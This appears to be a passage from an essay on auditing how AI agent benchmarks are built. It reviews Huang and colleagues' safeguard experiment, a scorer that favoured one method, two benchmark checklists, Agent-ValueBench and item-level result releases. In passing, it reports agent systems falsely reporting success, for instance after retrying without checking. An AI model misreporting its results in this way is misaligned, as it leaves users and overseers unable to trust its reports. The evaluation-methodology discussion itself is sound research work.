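| Intended claim | Combining the safeguards handles specified faults in three small systems |
| Authors | One research group, including the people who contributed the cases; OpenAI's Codex helped design the experiment and write the systems and the audit program |
| Shared sources and models | The same case reports and workshop records shaped the safeguards and the tests; the group did not consistently record which model versions it used |
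| Knowledge of results | A development pass revealed a fault in the definition of a correct outcome, which the group fixed before the reported run |
| Items proposed, revised and dropped | No families dropped after the final results; earlier changes not stated |
| Freeze | Code, families, arrangements and run order recorded locally before the reported run; no date in the paper and no public registration |
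| Verifier checks | A separate program agreed on all 2,160 outcomes; no independent human review |
| Number of families | 36, with ten variants each |
| Outside evidence | Company accounts of similar failures; no measured failure rates and no tasks from outsiders |
| Claims not supported | Success rates in real use; any benefit to engineers from the group's method of choosing patterns |

### Reading the answers

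Nearly all of these answers come from the paper, which is unusually open about its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues write that they chose the faults because the safeguards should address them, and that this "risks favorable benchmark construction". But for each system they also included one family that the safeguards were likely to fail, in which the trusted evidence is wrong. For instance, the business system receives an official record that names the wrong target, and it carries out the update correctly on that target. All three combined systems failed these families.

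The researchers changed the definition of a correct outcome after seeing results, so the change needs scrutiny. In the development pass, a run could count as correct if the final record, file or map was right, even if the system had reported failure. The corrected definition also requires the system to report success. This is sensible, since a system that wrongly reports failure may do the job twice.

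However, the correction can't explain the combined systems' lead, although it may have widened it. All 36 of their families ended in a correct completion, a permitted refusal or stop, or a false report of success, so they would have scored 33 under either definition. Without safeguards, ten families ended in other ways. Even if the final result was right in all ten, the old definition would have raised the score only from 5 to 15. The same calculation gives at most 27 for contracts alone and 17 for controls alone. Publishing the scores under both definitions would have settled the matter more simply.

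The 2,160 runs cover 36 families, each with ten variants, under six arrangements of the software. Besides the four arrangements in the table, the researchers tested one that only retries more often and an exact copy of the combined version under a different name. The ten variants of each family changed names, values and file contents but gave the same outcome in every case, so the evidence comes from the 36 families. Huang and colleagues report results by family and calculate no significance tests, because they picked the families deliberately.

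The audit program recomputed each outcome from the final databases and files without using any of the original scoring code. It agreed with the scorer on every outcome, which makes a simple programming mistake in the scorer unlikely. But the same group produced both programs with the same AI-assisted workflow. If the group had misjudged which refusals are acceptable, both programs would contain that error, so the agreement doesn't show that the scorer's error rate is zero.

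### A pilot whose scorer favoured one method

The paper also re-examines an older pilot by the group, in which a language model extracted legal obligations from Singapore's guidelines on the fair treatment of bank customers. The group compared six ways of organising the work, with one run each, and matched the extracted obligations against a 12-item checklist.

The best method scored an F1 of .643, compared with .429 for a single pass through the document. F1 combines the share of extracted obligations that match the checklist with the share of the checklist that the method found. Both methods extracted 16 obligations and the checklist has 12, so F1 = 2 × matches / (16 + 12). The best method therefore had nine matches and the single pass had six.

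The scorer matched an extracted obligation to one on the checklist when their combined score on five similarity measures was at least .36. Citing the same section of the document was worth up to .20, more than half the required total, and the leading method was designed to preserve section references. When Huang and colleagues removed the section measure and rescaled the others, the leading method fell to .286, or four matches, while the single pass stayed at .429.

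The altered scorer isn't necessarily better, because the researchers did not readjust the threshold of .36. But the result shows that the ranking depended on a feature built into both the method and the scorer. The checklist and part of the leading method also came from the same authoring work. A reviewer who saw this under "shared sources" could reasonably ask for the scores with each measure removed in turn. The original lead was also weak. The leading method and the single pass differed on five obligations, of which the leading method matched four and the single pass matched one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time.

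### What the study supports

The main experiment supports the causal claim that, in the tested systems, the combined safeguards prevented or contained most of the faults the researchers injected. It also shows that retrying without checking the result can increase false reports of success. One genuine example is enough to establish this second claim, so it matters less that the same people wrote the software and the tests. Even when nothing went wrong, the safeguards at least doubled the number of operations in each system.

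The study does not show that the combined systems are better than what an experienced engineer would build without the catalogue of patterns, because nobody outside the group built a competing system. It also does not test the group's procedure for choosing patterns, since the researchers already knew from the company cases which safeguards would help. Huang and colleagues propose testing the procedure in a separate experiment, where some engineers would get an ordinary checklist, some the patterns in a plain list, and some the same patterns with the selection procedure. They suggest a first trial with 24 engineers, mainly to find out whether a larger study is practical.

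An easier improvement would be to ask engineers who have not seen the safeguards to write 12 new fault families for the map system. If the combined version handled most of these too, the concern about favourable construction would be much weaker.

### What existing checklists leave out

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 13 items on reporting, all listed in the online version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*. Four cover open data and software, protection against leaked answers, and plans for updates. Two cover what the benchmark measures and whether it evaluates a model or a whole agent. Three cover known flaws and their effects. The last four cover statistical uncertainty, advice on interpreting flawed results, a non-AI baseline such as human experts, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

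Zhu and colleagues found no acknowledgement of design or implementation weaknesses in eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed. Audit items can reveal serious problems. For instance, scoring an agent that does nothing would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks.

Bean and colleagues' checklist has eight parts, from defining the property of interest to justifying the benchmark's validity. Its guidance on reused datasets comes closest to covering who wrote the items, since benchmark authors should document what they adapted and explain their changes. But 43.3% of the benchmarks in their review contained items that the benchmark authors wrote by hand, and 31.2% contained items generated by language models. For new items, the checklist covers how they were sampled and checked for quality, but not who wrote them or whether the writers knew the method under test.

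| Audit field | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote each part | Not covered | Not covered |
| Shared sources and models | Not covered | Reused datasets only |
| Knowledge of results | Not covered | Not covered |
| Items revised or dropped | Steps taken to correct flaws | Changes to reused datasets |
| Verifier errors | Covered in detail | Accuracy of automatic answer-reading |
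| Number of families | Statistical uncertainty in general | Sample size and uncertainty in general |
| Outside evidence | Human baselines | Real-world relevance and similar benchmarks |

Zhu and colleagues recommend investigating surprising results in pilot experiments, since repeated failure on an easy task may mean that the task is impossible. Bean and colleagues suggest revising a benchmark if the models' errors have little to do with the property it should measure. Both recommendations are sound, but neither checklist requires authors to record which results they had seen or whose failures prompted a change. A team could therefore inspect only the tasks that its own agent failed, remove some of them, describe the removals as quality control and still meet the reporting requirements.

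The construction audit can't replace these checklists, because it has no fields for software versions, trivial agents or leaked test data. Bean and colleagues advise authors to publish their checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skip. The audit could go in the same appendix, which would also help assessors by keeping everything in one place. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified no credit for describing how its makers looked for flaws, although developers had screened its tasks. They probably missed the description because it is in the release announcement.

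### A fuller example

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides much more of this information than most papers do. The benchmark tests which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent favours during a task. An automated process generated the simulated environments and tasks, and psychologists reviewed every one. Each task has two reference runs, one for each value. A language model scores the agents using a guide derived from the checkpoints in these runs.

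The paper includes a log of the review:

| Material | Candidates | Accepted unchanged | Repaired or rewritten | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 450 | 319 | 75 | 56 |
| Tasks | 5,120 | 3,642 | 693 | 785 |
| Reference runs | 10,240 | 7,544 | 1,126 | 1,570 |
| Scoring guides | 4,335 | 3,962 | 373 | 0 |

This log shows that people changed 16% of the tasks in the final benchmark. Dong and colleagues then froze the material and validated it with seven checks.

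| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | All environments and tasks | Every reference run could be replayed |
| Environment design | 60 environments | Average rating of 4.39 out of 5 |
| Task design | 120 tasks | Average rating of 4.34 out of 5 |
| Reference runs | 240 runs with their labels hidden | Most of the six psychologists picked the intended value in 95% |
| Scoring guides | 60 guides | Average rating of 3.85 out of 4 |
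| Model as judge | 100 agent runs | Agreed with psychologists on the favoured value, or on a near-tie, in 92% |
| Stability | Repeated runs and repeated judgements | Favoured value unchanged in 90.6% of runs and 96.4% of judgements |

In the rating studies, the psychologists generally did not know which model had produced a run or how the automatic judge had scored it. Dong and colleagues also report that the judge's most common mistake was to give full credit where people gave partial credit. This lets readers consider whether the judge might favour agents that do things halfway.

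The log would be more useful if it included reasons for the removals. Dong and colleagues list the criteria for reviewing tasks, such as realism and internal consistency, but the log doesn't record how many of the 785 removed tasks failed each one. The ratings cover only material that survived the review, so they support the quality of the final tasks but can't show whether the reviewers were right to remove the others. A blind review that mixed some removed tasks with retained ones would test this. The validation appendix also doesn't specify whether the psychologists who rated the final material had edited it earlier.

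Dong and colleagues also found that the checkpoints and the scoring guides agreed on the favoured value in 90.6% of 1,200 agent runs. When they swapped the labels of the two values, agreement fell to 12.8%. This drop adds little evidence, because swapping the labels reverses every verdict except a tie, so a large drop follows almost automatically from high initial agreement. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the guides come from the same checkpoints and that the comparison therefore tests internal consistency. The psychologists' judgements of unlabelled runs are better evidence, because the raters had neither the checkpoint labels nor the scoring guides.

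The form would contain little under "outside evidence". The psychologists gave the tasks an average of 4.23 out of 5 for realism, but the validation studies do not compare agents' choices in the benchmark with their choices in real use. The seven checks make the scores more credible as measurements of behaviour on these tasks, but they can't show that an agent that favours loyalty in the benchmark would also favour it in a real office.

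### Releasing the individual results

Benchmark authors write the construction audit themselves, so readers need the results on individual items to check it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing such results and supports its case with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

If a benchmark publishes each model's score on every item, readers can look for suspicious items without help from its developers. One method is to calculate the correlation between models' scores on an item and their total scores on all the others. A correlation near or below zero means that generally strong models do no better on the item than weak ones, which may point to an error in the answer key. The item may also test a different skill, so someone still has to read it.

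The same data can reveal problems that affect many items at once. A set of simple logic puzzles in the archive describes which animals fear which others and asks, for example, what Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped puzzles that the same models tended to get right or wrong, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, although the puzzles were supposed to test deduction.

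If the permission team lists each item's family, author and revisions, a reader could recalculate the module's advantage without the items its developers wrote. The reader could also check whether the advantage came mainly from items the team had revised after a test run.

### Cost, leaked items and remaining bias

A small team can fill in most of the audit form with little work if it logs who wrote what and when from the start. Reconstructing these facts a year later is much harder. Releasing item-level results doesn't require running the agents again, though someone has to convert and check the files. Measuring the verifier's errors takes the most work, because people have to read many runs. A team without time for this can write "not measured" and avoid claims that depend on small differences between agents.

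If items are published, future models may also see them in training and then score well by remembering the answers. This does not affect existing results, but it can ruin the benchmark for later comparisons. The form itself reveals little, because it can describe items by number, source and reason for removal without printing them. For the items and responses, OpenEval suggests keeping some back, giving access only to verified users, or publishing after a fixed delay.

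Huang and colleagues recommend keeping three collections: a public set for routine testing, a hidden set owned by a reviewer outside the team, and new incidents from real use that nobody has assessed yet. Once a hidden item has guided a repair, it should move to the public set, and the reviewer should replace it. If every item is hidden, outsiders can't check the answer key, so a team that needs secrecy should let at least one independent reviewer read everything.

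The most serious objection is that disclosure doesn't remove bias. Huang and colleagues describe how their cases shaped both the safeguards and the tests, but the 36 families are as favourable as they would have been without that disclosure. Readers might even trust a frank report more than its evidence deserves. Disclosure could also put honest authors at a disadvantage, since a paper with an empty form may look cleaner than one that lists its problems.

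This objection is correct about the result itself, which only new evidence can strengthen, but disclosure shows which evidence is missing. Huang and colleagues need a set of faults written by outsiders, and Dong and colleagues need a comparison with agents in real use. Reviewers can reduce the disadvantage for honest authors by treating an empty field as worse than an unfavourable answer, as in the table of missing answers. They should also check that the fields are consistent. For example, if the permission team writes that the same people made the list, the module and the items, and that nobody else has tested the module, the team's last field must rule out claims about lapses that are not on the list.
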